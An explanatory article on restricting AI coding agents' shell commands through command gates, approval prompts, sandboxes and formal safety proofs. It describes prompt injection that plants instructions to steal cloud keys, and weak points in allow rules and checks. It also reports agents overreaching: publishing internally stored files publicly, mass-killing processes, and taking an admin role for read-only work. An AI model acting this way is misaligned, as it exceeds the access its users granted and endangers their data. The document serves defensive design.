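# Restricting AI agents to shell commands that can be shown to be safe: command checks, human approval and sandboxes

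## How an agent runs a shell command and where it can be stopped

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that opens and edits files, runs programs and returns the results to the model, which then proposes the next action. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. Agents run most programs through a shell, a program such as Bash that reads a line of text, expands it and starts the programs it names.

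A shell command can do nearly anything the user's account can do, from listing a directory to erasing it. One way to limit the damage is to automatically run only commands that a checker can show to be safe, ask a person about the rest, and confine every command that runs. These measures require a policy, which is a set of rules for what effects commands may and may not have. An effect is what a command changes or starts when it runs, such as files it writes or deletes, programs it launches, or data it sends.

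Software work depends on a very large number of programs (compilers, test runners, package managers, version control), and the shell gives an agent access to all of them through one interface. Agents also have narrower tools, such as one to search files and another to edit them. If developers withheld the shell and left only those tools, an agent could not run the tests to find out whether its change works, and a person would have to do it. OpenAI (2026), describing how its staff use Codex, lists reviewing repositories, running commands and working with development tools among the tasks that people previously had to do themselves.

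### From a line of text to a system call

Suppose a user wants a fresh build of a project and the model responds with `rm -r "$BUILD/out"` to delete the old build output. So far the model has only produced text, in a fixed format that names the shell as the tool and gives the line as its argument. The agent's software then reads this request and starts a shell with that line as input. In the notation of OpenAI's *Rules*, this invocation is written `["bash", "-lc", "<full script>"]`. The last of the three arguments holds the entire line, however many commands it contains.

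The shell then splits the line into words and operators, replaces `$BUILD` with the value of the variable `BUILD`, and strips the quotation marks. In other lines it would also replace `~` with the home directory's path and `*` with matching file names, or run a nested command and insert its output. If `BUILD` holds `/home/ana/site/build`, the result is a list of three items: `rm`, `-r` and `/home/ana/site/build/out`. If the variable has no value, the shell by default substitutes nothing and continues, so the same text from the model produces `/out`, a directory at the top of the file system, as the last item.

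Next the shell creates a new process and requests that the kernel, the core of the operating system, load the program `rm` with that list of arguments. `rm` never receives the original line. It makes system calls, which are requests from a running program to the kernel, to list the directory's entries, with a separate call to remove each file and each emptied directory. A program that sends data makes other system calls to create a network socket and connect it. Files disappear or connections open only at this stage. The software then collects whatever the program printed and passes it to the model as text.

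A command exists first as a line of text, then as an argument list, and then as a stream of system calls. A check on the text leaves time to ask a person for approval, but it has to predict how the shell and then the program will interpret that text. A check on system calls doesn't need this prediction, but it happens while the command is running, when the command may already have done part of its work.

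A shell command can be stopped in three places. A command gate is software between the agent and the shell that decides whether to let each command run. Anthropic stresses that Claude Code, not the model, enforces its permission rules, so instructions in a prompt influence what the model attempts but don't change what Claude Code permits.

When the gate cannot clear a command, it can escalate, which means sending the command to a reviewer instead of running it. The reviewer may be a person or a second AI model, called a reviewer model. Claude Code, for example, shows the user the command with a short description, such as "Run the test suite", and asks them to approve or refuse it. The reviewer sees much the same text as the gate but, unlike a fixed rule, can compare it with what the user asked for.

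The last place to stop a command is the running process. A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, on what a process can read, write and reach. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, these limits hold even when an allowed command does more than its name suggests, because the system applies them to the process and all its child processes. OpenAI's *Sandbox* makes the same point about Git, package managers and test runners that Codex starts. The limits don't depend on what a command is for, so a process that is allowed to write to a directory can also wreck it. Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can still delete the user's working directory.

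### A session of six commands

An agent is working on a web application. It has a workspace, the directory in which it is meant to work, and in the course of an afternoon it proposes these commands:

```
grep -rn TODO src
pytest
npm install
rm -r "$BUILD/out"
cat ~/.aws/credentials
git push
```

`grep -rn TODO src` searches every file under `src` for the word TODO and prints the matching lines with their file names and line numbers. It doesn't change any files. The risk is in the output, which goes to the model and may include a password or a sentence that someone wrote hoping an agent would read it.

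The command `pytest` runs a project's Python tests. Its text reveals almost nothing about its effects, because the program loads the test files it finds and executes the code in them, some of which the agent may have just written. A test that empties a database will empty the real one if the tests are configured to connect to it.

`npm install` downloads the JavaScript packages that the project lists, and the packages those depend on, and writes them to disk. It may also run installation scripts included in the packages. The user is therefore trusting code written by many strangers, which can change between installations.

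The deletion, `rm -r "$BUILD/out"`, depends on the value of `BUILD`, which the command does not show. If the variable is unset, the command targets `/out`, and a stale value makes it delete another project's output. Anthropic recommends writing such deletions with `${DIR:?}`, which makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is unset or empty but does not catch a wrong value.

`cat ~/.aws/credentials` prints the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep a user's access keys. Like `grep`, it only reads, so a policy that restricts only writing and deleting would allow it. But the keys are then in the conversation, which is sent to the model's provider, and the agent can use them in any later command.

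`git push` sends local commits to a remote repository on another machine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) notes that the same push can be routine or a leak depending on its destination, since code from a team's private repository does not belong in a public one. A push may also trigger a deployment that affects customers.

### Honest mistakes and planted instructions

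Some damage happens while an agent is working on the task it was given. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a case from a Reddit post in which a developer had Claude Code carry out eleven repairs on copies of his files and told it to leave the originals alone. The last job involved clearing out an old test environment. That environment contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the live files. The clean-up deleted about 55,550 files, of which 48,218 were live, along with the stored history in the local Git repository. volny.centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* adds that the deletion ran inside a Python script the agent had written. The script was supposed not to follow symbolic links, but junctions are not symbolic links, and it followed them.

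The story rests on one user's account, since deleted, but the mechanism is plausible. A check of the command line alone would have found a call to Python and no visible deletion. A sandbox that limits writes outside the workspace would have helped only if the live files were outside it, and Anthropic's own sandbox does not run on native Windows in any case. *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, by the Codex user lasertiger, describes another unverified loss of this type.

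Other mistakes are closer to overreach, where the agent has a legitimate goal but takes more than the goal requires. Anthropic lists three from its own offices, all of which its reviewer model blocked. When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. During a long session, it tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of containers on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. When asked to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to use a role with full administrative control. None of the three involved an attacker or a misunderstood file system.

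It is hard to tell how common this is in ordinary use. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under the reviewer model. Neither figure is a base rate, because the sample included only flagged sessions.

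The other source of danger is prompt injection, in which the agent reads text in a file, web page or log and mistakes it for instructions. A model takes in the user's request, the contents of files and the output of commands as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from quoted text. In the session above, `grep` might print a comment from a third-party file containing instructions to fetch the cloud keys and send them somewhere. If the model complies, the attacker chooses the next commands, which run with the user's permissions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns of this and advises caution about enabling network access or web search.

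Models vary widely in their susceptibility to injection attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each on model versions current in July 2026. Anthropic reports that, with permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and in 0.09% on average against Anthropic's latest models. Because Anthropic commissioned the test and its own models did better, a replication would be useful. The scenarios also ran through a browser integration that Trajectory Labs built for the test, so the rates may not carry over to an agent that mostly reads source code.

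Anyone measuring a check needs to distinguish honest mistakes from attacks. A check that catches 99% of past accidents will probably catch most future ones, because honest mistakes aren't disguised. An attacker chooses the text injected into the agent's input and can keep trying until a command falls into the 1% that the check misses. An injection also doesn't need any single alarming command. A command that reads a secret and another that sends data out are each ordinary on their own, but together they can leak the secret.

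### Allow, ask, deny

A gate returns one of three verdicts on a command: allow, which lets it run without interruption; ask, which passes the decision to a reviewer; or deny, which stops it from running. The two most important errors are the false allow, where the gate lets through a command whose effects break the policy, and the needless prompt, where it requests approval for a command that the policy permits. After a denial, the agent learns of the refusal and usually tries another approach, which the gate then has to check separately.

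Products differ in which rule they apply when several match. Claude Code checks for a deny rule, then an ask rule, then an allow rule, and applies the first match. Codex labels its rules allow, prompt and forbidden and applies the most restrictive match, which has the same effect. Docker's *Permissions* gives the order for its agent software as deny, allow, ask. A Docker user who wants a prompt for all Git commands except one harmless form can therefore add an allow rule for that form, but in Claude Code the general ask rule would still take precedence.

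"Ask" can also mean asking a reviewer model instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, the default settings required the user's approval for every file write and every Bash command. By August, Anthropic had begun to make auto mode the default. In this mode, a reviewer model takes the user's place for most actions. Current versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. Codex offers a comparable reviewer, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that it changes who reviews a request but not the sandbox or its limits.

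Course slides from UT Austin reduce the subject to two questions, what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Claude Code starts with the second. Its gate sorts commands by their text, and its sandbox is off until the user turns it on. By default, Codex first limits what the agent can touch, running commands immediately in a sandbox that restricts writes to the workspace and temporary directories and blocks network access. It asks for approval when a command needs access beyond those limits.

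Under Codex's defaults, `grep` and `pytest` run without approval, as does the deletion if its target is in the workspace. If `BUILD` is unset, the target becomes `/out` and the system blocks the deletion. `npm install` and `git push` need the network, so Codex requests approval. In Claude Code's auto mode, `grep` runs as a read-only command, while the tests, installation, deletion and push go to the reviewer model unless the user has written a rule for them. Anthropic has that model allow the installation of packages the project declares and ordinary pushes to the repository in use. By default, the model blocks forced pushes, as well as forced recursive deletions whose target is a variable it has not seen assigned.

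Reading the credentials file is harder to stop. `cat` belongs to the same read-only set as `grep`, though in auto mode such commands can also go to the reviewer model, which by default blocks the printing of a live key. Anthropic notes that its sandbox's default settings still let commands read `~/.aws/credentials`, and in Codex the user can add a setting that makes local secrets unreadable. With the network off, no command can send the keys anywhere, but once `cat` has printed them, they become part of the conversation and leave the machine with the next request to the model.

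## What it means to prove a command safe

A gate that runs a command without asking anyone relies on the claim that nothing the command does will break the policy. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026), a study of the command gates in eight coding agents, defines most of the terms needed to state that claim exactly. A command s starts in a state σ, which consists of the workspace, the other files on the machine and the environment variables the shell inherits, such as `BUILD`. Eff(s, σ) stands for the effects of running s from σ with no sandbox, meaning the processes it launches and the lasting changes it makes to files. A policy Π divides effects into permitted and prohibited ones.

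Li uses these definitions to test gates. Each test runs a command in one state and counts a violation if the gate allowed the command and at least one prohibited effect occurred. One such run is enough to show that a command is unsafe. No number of harmless runs shows that it is safe, because the next state may produce a different result. A proof of safety therefore has to cover a whole set of starting states, Σ, which contains every state the checker must consider:

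> A command s is safe under Π if, for every σ in Σ, Π permits every effect in Eff(s, σ).

Some commands behave differently on two runs from the same state, for instance because a server sends a different reply. For those, Eff(s, σ) has to include the effects of every possible run.

### One deletion, several verdicts

Take `rm -r "$BUILD/out"` from the session above, with `/home/ana/site` as the workspace and a policy that permits deletions only inside it.

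| Value of `BUILD` | Path that `rm` receives | Inside the workspace? |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/site/build` | `/home/ana/site/build/out` | yes |
| `/home/ana/old-site/build` | `/home/ana/old-site/build/out` | no |
| unset or empty | `/out` | no |

If the gate can read the variable and finds the first value, it only has to account for states in which `BUILD` has that value. The command is then almost provably safe. The remaining risk is that `build` is a symbolic link to a directory elsewhere, in which case the deletion happens there. If the gate can read only the text of the command, it has to account for all three rows, and the command is unsafe. An unset `BUILD` does damage only on a machine where `/out` exists and the user's account has permission to delete it, but one such state is enough to disprove the claim that the command is safe.

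The verdict also depends on the policy. A ban on all deletion rules out the first row too. A policy that permits deletions anywhere in Ana's home directory allows the second row but still not the third.

To know what `rm` does, the checker needs a command specification, a precise statement of which options and arguments a program takes and what effects each form has, because neither the text nor the state contains this information. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, specify `rm -f -r` with two conditions: the path exists before the command runs, and afterwards it does not and the program reports success. *Caruca* (2025) points out that Shseer, a tool that looks for bugs in shell scripts by reasoning about such conditions, needs a complete specification for every invocation, because scripts change the file system only through commands.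 If a specification is wrong, even a flawless proof may describe a different program from the one on the machine. Li's theorems about ShellPlan, a gate built for the same study, therefore assume that each program with a specification behaves as specified.

The set of states also needs limits. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues observe in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* that almost any script has a dangerous execution in some pathological environment. If Σ includes a machine on which an attacker has replaced `ls`, then even `ls` is unsafe. Li assumes that the attacker controls the files inside the workspace and the text that the agent reads, but trusts the inherited environment and the configuration and installed programs outside the workspace. Under that assumption, no attacker chose the value of `BUILD`, though it may still be stale, and an attacker may have planted a link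 inside the workspace.

### The Steam deletion of 2015

Valve, which runs the games service Steam, shipped a script to its Linux users that could cause this type of deletion. Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* dates the first report on GitHub to 14 January 2015, when a user called keyvin wrote that Steam had deleted everything they owned on the system after they moved its folder. The loss included a 3-terabyte external drive that held the user's backups, according to PC Gamer's *Valve investigating scary sounding Steam bug on Linux*. As CIO's *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal files* explains, the script could delete only files that the user had permission to write, so it deleted personal files such as photos but left the operating system intact.

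These are the lines that matter:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
# ... 342 more lines ...
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

`$0` holds the path used to start the script, and `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it, so `/opt/steam/update.sh` becomes `/opt/steam`. The script enters this directory with `cd`, prints its path and stores that output in `STEAMROOT`, so the last line deletes the old installation as intended.

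Suppose someone starts the script from its own directory as plain `update.sh`. There is no slash to cut at, so `cd` tries to enter a directory called `update.sh` and fails. The `&&` runs `echo` only if `cd` succeeds, so nothing is printed and `STEAMROOT` ends up empty. The last line becomes `rm -rf /*`, which deletes every file the user can write. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019), which defines the shell's behaviour mathematically, cites the case as a misunderstanding of expansion.

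According to TechRadar's *Valve investigating Steam bug that could evaporate your entire hard drive*, Valve said that the bug had affected a "handful of users" and that the company could not reproduce it. Both are to be expected from a command that is harmless in nearly every state a developer is likely to try.

Inspecting the script's text is a poor substitute here for reasoning about its possible states. Lazarek and colleagues show two repairs that differ by a single character. Both compare the real path of `$STEAMROOT/` with `/`. The first deletes only if the two differ, so it can never delete from the root, while the second deletes only if they are equal, which means it can only delete from the root. ShellCheck, a widely used tool that searches scripts for known bad patterns, does not identify the first repair as safe or the second as certainly wrong. *Statically Analyzing Shell Scripts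 and Their Effects in Context* proposes checking the script's behaviour instead, in this case whether it deletes the root directory.

The comparison with `/` rules out only `/` itself. If the repaired script sits in `/home`, `STEAMROOT` becomes `/home`, which passes the check, and the script deletes every user's files.

### Why no checker can settle every command

Could a sufficiently clever checker give the right verdict on every command? Consider this line, under a policy that forbids deleting the thesis:

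```
./P; rm ~/thesis.tex
```

Suppose the file exists, the program P only computes (it writes no files and opens no connections), and nothing interrupts it. The shell starts `rm` once P has finished, so the line deletes the thesis if P halts and is safe if P runs forever. We could therefore use a checker that judged every line of this form correctly to determine whether any program P halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so no such checker exists.

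Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to nearly every question about behaviour. According to course notes from Brown University, the property in question must be non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others lack it, and extensional, meaning that two programs with the same input-output behaviour either both have it or both lack it. The theorem does not cover the length of a script, which is not extensional and is easy to measure. The property "deletes the thesis" is extensional if we count effects as output. The notes prove the theorem with the same construction as above, a program that first runs the program whose halting is in doubt and then behaves like one that has the property.

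Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could answer the question by following P until it stops or returns to an earlier state. This is useless in practice, because one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states. A time limit on commands also makes the question decidable in principle, but the obvious way to answer it is to run P on a copy of the machine until the limit expires, which reveals the outcome from only one starting state. A gate normally needs static analysis, which means working out what a command would do without running it.

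The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every command, but a checker can still be right about particular commands, such as `pwd`, which prints the name of the current directory. Lecture notes from King's College London say that static analysis may answer yes, no or "don't know", which makes even the halting problem manageable, since one could always answer "don't know". The notes call that silly, and for a gate it would mean asking for approval of every command. Aarhus University's *Static Analysis* describes the engineering task as giving only safe answers while making them useful as often as possible.

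Wellesley College's *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007) names two program analysis techniques, restricted systems and conservative approximations, and a command gate can use both. Restriction means considering only a simple part of the shell language, for example lines of plain words with no loops, in which every program has a specification. It is easy to check whether a line belongs to that part and to compare its specified effects with the policy. Approximation means considering every possibility for whatever the checker doesn't know. If the policy permits the effects for every possible value of a variable, it permits them for the actual value. The gate clears the commands it can prove safe and escalates the rest.

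Docs.rs' *shell_risk.rs*, a source file from a Rust library for running agents, follows this plan. It reserves one category for commands that are "provably read-only" and by default sends everything it cannot prove safe to approval, including any line it fails to parse. The word "provably" calls for some caution, since the proof rests on a hand-written list of sixty command prefixes, some special rules for Git and a check for dangerous arguments. The file's comments identify the sandbox as the security boundary that protects the host.

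### Sound gates and needless prompts

Soundness and completeness are properties of the gate as a whole. A gate is sound if every command it allows is safe. It is complete if it allows every safe command, so it causes no needless prompts.

| | The command is safe | The command is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The gate allows it | correct | false allow |
| The gate asks | needless prompt | correct |

A gate can easily be sound by asking about everything, or complete by allowing everything. A gate that always reaches a verdict can't be both, because it would allow exactly the safe commands and so decide safety, which the argument about P rules out. Such a gate, if sound, must therefore ask about infinitely many safe commands. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could list them in a table of exceptions and make the gate complete as well. The proof doesn't establish how often these commands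 come up in ordinary work, and a developer who mostly lists files and runs searches may rarely encounter one.

Many needless prompts are not caused by undecidability. For example, the classifier in Docs.rs refuses any line with `||`, which runs the right-hand command only if the left-hand one fails. According to its comments, this condition means the line can't be proven read-only. But if both commands are read-only in every state, the line is read-only whether or not the second one runs. The prompt comes from a simple parser, and a somewhat better one would remove it.

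Other unnecessary prompts occur because the gate allows for many possible starting states. If it must consider every value of `BUILD`, it prompts the user about `rm -r "$BUILD/out"` every time, even though the variable usually holds the right path and the command is harmless. Reading the actual value would avoid the prompt, but the verdict would then hold only for that value, so the gate would have to check again if the value changed before the command ran.

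Tools that search for bugs often make optimistic assumptions instead. SaSh, the analyser that Lazarek and colleagues built, found 115 of 116 documented bugs in real shell programs and raised no false alarms on the repaired versions. It does this by assuming that a command without a specification has no effects, and that commands succeed unless the script explicitly handles their failure. These assumptions are sensible for a developer reading warnings, since a tool that warned about every conceivable problem would flag almost every `rm`. They would be unsound in a gate, because an unknown program would raise no warning and would be allowed to run.

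The bug that SaSh missed was in a Debian installation script. When asked to print a list of packages, the script also deleted the directory that the user had named. Scripts are often meant to delete a directory that the user names, so the program's behaviour alone doesn't show that this was a mistake. A policy can specify which effects are permitted, but a command may satisfy it completely and still not be what the user wanted.

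### Who supplies the proof

In all eight agents that Li tested, the gate analyzes the command itself to decide whether it is safe. The agent could instead supply an argument that the command is safe, which the gate would only have to check. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) developed this arrangement for machine code from untrusted sources. It built on *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996), which applied the arrangement to programs that run inside an operating system's kernel.

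The recipient of the code first publishes a safety policy as formal rules, and the supplier attaches a proof that the code obeys them. Before running the code, the recipient computes from it a logical formula, the verification condition, whose truth guarantees compliance, and checks that the attached proof proves this formula. The recipient has to trust only the policy and the checker, not whoever wrote the proof, and Necula reports that a simple version of the checker's core rules fits in a couple of pages of code. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the code still obeys the policy. Code that passes runs without further checks, and in Necula's experiments filters for network packets ran ten times faster than equivalents in an interpreted safe language.

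A language model would fit the role of the untrusted supplier. Suppose that the agent writes out the value of `BUILD` and proposes `rm -r /home/ana/site/build/out`, with this argument attached:

1. The line contains no variable, wildcard or other element that the shell would expand, so `rm` receives the same arguments in every state.
2. According to its specification, `rm -r` deletes the given path and everything beneath it, and does not follow symbolic links that it finds there.
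3. The path begins with `/home/ana/site/` and contains no step back up to a parent directory.
4. No directory on the way to `out` is a symbolic link, so everything the command deletes is inside the workspace.

A short program can check the first three steps against the text and the specification. The fourth is a claim about the disk, so the gate has to check the disk itself, and the claim must still be true when `rm` runs.

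The gate could have found the proof itself for a command this simple. Having the agent supply the proof is most useful when finding one is much harder than checking it, and Necula names loops as the main case. Proving something about a loop requires an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, such as "every path still to be deleted is inside the build directory". Finding a good invariant can be very difficult, but checking a proposed one is routine. Necula also lets the supplier add run-time tests to the code where they make the proof easier, much as the agent here replaced a variable with its value.

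Even so, Necula thought proofs by direct verification were unlikely to scale to programs of realistic size, and had more hope for compilers that generate the proof as they translate the program. Shell commands are also difficult because a proof can only cover behavior that has been specified. A proof that `pytest` is safe would have to cover the test files, the code they run and every library they load. Without specifications for all of that code, even a model that writes excellent proofs about the shell could not prove the command safe.

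### Read-only does not mean harmless

So far the policy has mostly concerned deletion, but people who call a command safe may have other properties in mind. The commands from the session show how these properties differ, because a command can have one and lack another. An entry of "depends" means that the command's text alone is not enough to determine whether it has the property.

| Command | Writes only inside the workspace | Deletes nothing | Uses no network | Reads no secrets |
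|---|---|---|---|---|
| `grep -rn TODO src` | yes | yes | yes | depends on the files |
| `cat ~/.aws/credentials` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `rm -r "$BUILD/out"` | depends on `BUILD` | no | yes | yes |
| `pytest` | depends on the tests | depends on the tests | depends on the tests | depends on the tests |
| `git push` | depends on hooks | depends on hooks | no, with a remote server | no, if it logs in with a stored key |

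Hooks are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain points, such as just before a push.

Each property requires its own proof. To show that a command writes only inside the workspace, the checker has to know where every path leads, including paths that go through links. Proving that a command deletes no files doesn't prove that it preserves their contents, because the command could still overwrite a file with nothing. A policy against data loss therefore has to cover both deletion and overwriting.

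It is even harder to prove that a command won't expose secrets. A checker can recognise the path of a credentials file, but a password pasted into a source file has no special path, so no analysis of the `grep` line can show that its output is free of secrets. A flat ban on reading secrets would also stop many ordinary pushes, which need a key to log in. Li leaves this property and denial of service out of the formal model, which records only launched processes and changed files, so a valid proof in that model would show `cat ~/.aws/credentials` to be safe.

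A program's name doesn't always show whether a command is read-only. Several standard inspection tools have options that write a file or start another program, and each of the eight checkers that Li tested allowed some commands of this kind. A read-only command writes nothing, but it can still tie up the machine by searching an entire disk, and its output may expose keys or contain planted instructions.

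The properties also differ in whether a sequence of commands is safe when each command is safe separately. If two commands each write only inside the workspace from every state in Σ, then so does the pair, as long as Σ includes the state that the first one leaves behind. This condition matters because the first command may edit the test file that the second one runs. Keeping secrets on the machine doesn't carry over from single commands to sequences. A read and an upload that the policy permits separately can together leak a key, so a checker has to follow the data from one command to the next.

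## Lists of permitted and forbidden commands

The simplest command gate compares the text of a command with entries that someone wrote in advance, without working out what the command would do. An allowlist contains commands that run without asking for approval, and a denylist contains commands that the gate refuses.

### How a rule is written

Claude Code reads its rules from settings files. This fragment is shortened from an example in Anthropic's *Configure permissions*:

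```
"allow": ["Bash(npm run *)", "Bash(git commit *)"],
"deny":  ["Bash(git push *)"]
```

These rules let the agent make commits and run a project's scripts for npm, the JavaScript package manager, without prompting the user. Claude Code blocks any command that begins with `git push`. The star matches any text, including spaces, and a rule without a star matches only one exact command. `Bash(ls *)` covers `ls` with any arguments, but `Bash(ls*)`, without the space, also covers `lsof`, a different program.

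The words before the first star limit a rule, so a star placed too early can make the rule much broader than it looks. An older version of the same documentation included `Bash(git * main)` among its sample allow rules. The star there stands for the subcommand, so the rule permits merging and pushing as well as viewing the log. It also permits options that make Git start another program. Claude Code now warns at startup about allow rules of this form.

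Codex uses prefix rules, which compare a command's argument list with a pattern, item by item from the left. OpenAI uses the rule below internally, except for the two test examples, which come from its documentation. `gh` is GitHub's command-line program, and `pr` refers to pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project.

```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]],
    decision = "allow",
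    justification = "Allows read-only GitHub PR inspection via gh CLI.",
    match = ["gh pr view 7888"],
    not_match = ["gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888"],
)
```

The inner list gives alternatives for the third position, and any arguments can follow it. The second example doesn't match because `--repo` is in the third position, even though this command also only displays a pull request. A rule's decision can be `allow`, `prompt` or `forbidden`. With `allow`, a matching command runs outside the sandbox without a prompt, so a rule that is too broad removes both protections.

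Codex checks the `match` and `not_match` examples when it loads the file, which catches a pattern that is wider or narrower than its author intended. OpenAI also provides a command that reports which rules apply to a given line and the resulting verdict. Both test only whether a command matches, so every example can still pass if the author is wrong about what `gh pr view` does.

### When several rules apply

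In both Claude Code and Codex, the stricter rule takes precedence even when a more specific one would permit the command. If a Claude Code user denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers all of Amazon's cloud commands, an allow rule for the harmless `aws s3 ls` has no effect. To run that command, the user has to remove the general denial, then either deny the dangerous subcommands one by one or rely on approval prompts for them.

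This is inconvenient, but it makes restrictions easy to reason about. Adding a deny rule can only reduce what runs, regardless of which file it is in or what other rules permit. According to Anthropic, a denial in either the user's or the project's settings overrides a permission in the other. The exception is a type of extension called a mod, which can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has neither centrally managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login.

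Rules can also come with a project, since teams often keep the settings file in the same repository as the code. A stranger's repository could therefore include rules that allow dangerous commands. Claude Code ignores a project's allow rules until the user accepts a dialog that lists them, but it applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately because they only add restrictions. Codex loads a project's rules only if the user has marked the project's configuration as trusted.

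### Joined commands, pipes and redirections

If a check covered only the start of a line, an agent could easily bypass it by accident. For example, `pytest && git push` runs tests and then sends code to another machine. Claude Code therefore splits a line wherever the shell would start a new command, and runs the line without a prompt only if every part is allowed. A deny or ask rule applies if any part matches, even one nested inside a loop or another command's arguments.

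Codex splits a line into separate commands only when it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If the line contains a variable, wildcard, redirection or loop, Codex treats the whole script as a single call to the shell and compares that call with the rules. OpenAI describes this as conservative, which is true for allow rules, because permission for one program doesn't cover a script that contains it. But it makes forbidden rules less strict, because a rule against a program doesn't match an unsplit script that contains it. The approval settings and the sandbox then have to handle such scripts.

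Salesforce documents a stricter scheme for Agentforce Vibes, its coding agent. Users list safe commands one per line, either exactly or with `...` at the end to permit any arguments. In a chain joined by `&&` or `;`, every command must be on the list, unless the user has listed the whole chain. Pipes, which pass one program's output to another, and redirections, which connect a program to a file, always require approval, whatever the list contains. Salesforce says it requires approval because these operators can change what a command does and may help to send data out.

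A strict command check can ask the user to approve `grep -rn TODO src | head`, even though it only shows the first few search results. Claude Code runs it without asking because it recognises both programs as read-only. Redirections need more care, since adding `> notes.txt` to the search makes it write to a file. Claude Code checks the target as if the agent were editing that file directly, so permission to run the program doesn't by itself allow writing to the file.

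Some programs are wrappers that only start another program, such as `timeout` in `timeout 30 npm test`, which stops the tests after thirty seconds. Claude Code removes a fixed set of wrappers before matching, so a rule for `npm test` still applies. If a line starts by setting variables, a deny rule still matches whatever they are, but an allow rule matches only if they are among the few that Anthropic considers safe. This difference is sensible, because a deny rule that matches too much causes a refusal, while an allow rule that does so causes a false allow.

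### How one approval becomes a lasting rule

Few people write a long allowlist by hand. Most entries probably come from prompts that let the user approve a command and not be asked again. When Claude Code asks about `npm test`, for example, it offers to stop asking about `npm test *`. The user has read only one command, but the saved rule allows it with any arguments in every future session in the same repository. Approval of a file edit, by comparison, lasts only until the session ends.

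If the user approves a joined command this way, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. After `git status && npm test`, it saves a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` already counts as read-only. Claude Code does not offer to save a rule when the prompt cannot show everything the rule would permit.

Codex saves such approvals in a file in the user's home directory, so they carry over to other projects. It may also propose a prefix when it asks to run something outside the sandbox. OpenAI advises users to review the proposed prefix carefully. A shorter prefix can permit far more. For example, `["git", "status"]` permits a status report, while `["git"]` permits everything Git can do. Salesforce recommends reviewing the list periodically and removing commands no longer in use.

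### What a match establishes

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, define a deny rule as a function that takes a command and its arguments and returns true or false. They point out that the result depends on the form of the command and not on its effects. The same is true of allow rules, and the definition of safety from the previous section shows what an allow rule therefore assumes. Let M(R) be the set of all commands that match a rule R:

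> An allow rule R is sound under Π if every command in M(R) is safe under Π.

A rule R that contains a star matches an infinite set of commands, M(R). The gate can check quickly and reliably that a command is in this set, but whoever wrote the rule had to judge that every command in it is safe. A match is therefore evidence about a command's effects only to the extent that this person knew the program, including the options they never use.

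The standard program `find` is a good test of this. Its usual job is to search, as in the first of these lines:

```
find build -name '*.tmp'
find build -name '*.tmp' -delete
```

The first command prints the name of every temporary file under `build`, and the second deletes those files. According to the GNU manual, `find` prints its matches unless the command specifies another action, such as `-delete`. Someone who has only used `find` to search might reasonably put it on an allowlist as a read-only program.

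Even the order of the words matters. `find` evaluates its arguments as an expression, and GNU warns that putting `-delete` first makes it try to delete everything below the starting directory. If the second line had `-delete` before `-name`, it would contain the same words but would also delete files that aren't temporary.

The prefix rule `["find"]` matches both lines, and a longer prefix can't exclude `-delete` in general, because the option may come after any number of directories and search conditions. Claude Code therefore treats `find` specially. It runs plain searches as read-only, but a general rule such as `Bash(find *)` does not approve the forms that delete files, write files or start other programs. To permit one of those, the user has to write out the full command, for example `Bash(find build -type f -delete)`. This doesn't work for the deletion above, because Claude Code would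 read the star in `*.tmp` as a wildcard, so it prompts the user for that command every time.

The shell can also add an option that isn't in the command as written. If a directory contains a file whose name looks like an option, the shell may expand an unquoted `*` to that name and pass it to the program. Claude Code therefore asks for approval when commands such as `find`, `sort` and `sed` contain unquoted wildcards, because they have options that can write files or start programs. It doesn't ask about `ls *.ts`, because `ls` only reads, whichever options it is given.

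All of these exceptions come from knowledge about particular programs. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes a similar built-in distinction under the `untrusted` approval setting. Codex automatically runs only read operations known to be safe, and it asks the user about destructive Git operations and about Git options that redirect output or override configuration. A user who adds an unfamiliar program to either product's allowlist has to find that program's dangerous options alone.

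### Programs that run the project's own code

For some programs, knowing what every option does is not enough to tell whether a command is safe. For example, `pytest` executes whatever the project's test files contain. According to the pytest documentation, it also automatically finds and imports files called `conftest.py`, so code from the project can run before the first test begins.

Allowing `pytest` to run without approval means trusting the project's code, including code that hasn't been written yet. An agent can normally edit files in the workspace, so it could write any Python program into a test file and run it with `pytest`. The command would be the same whatever the file contained, so a check of the command alone wouldn't detect the change. The same problem applies to `npm run` and `npm test`, which run commands defined in `package.json`, a file the agent can usually edit.

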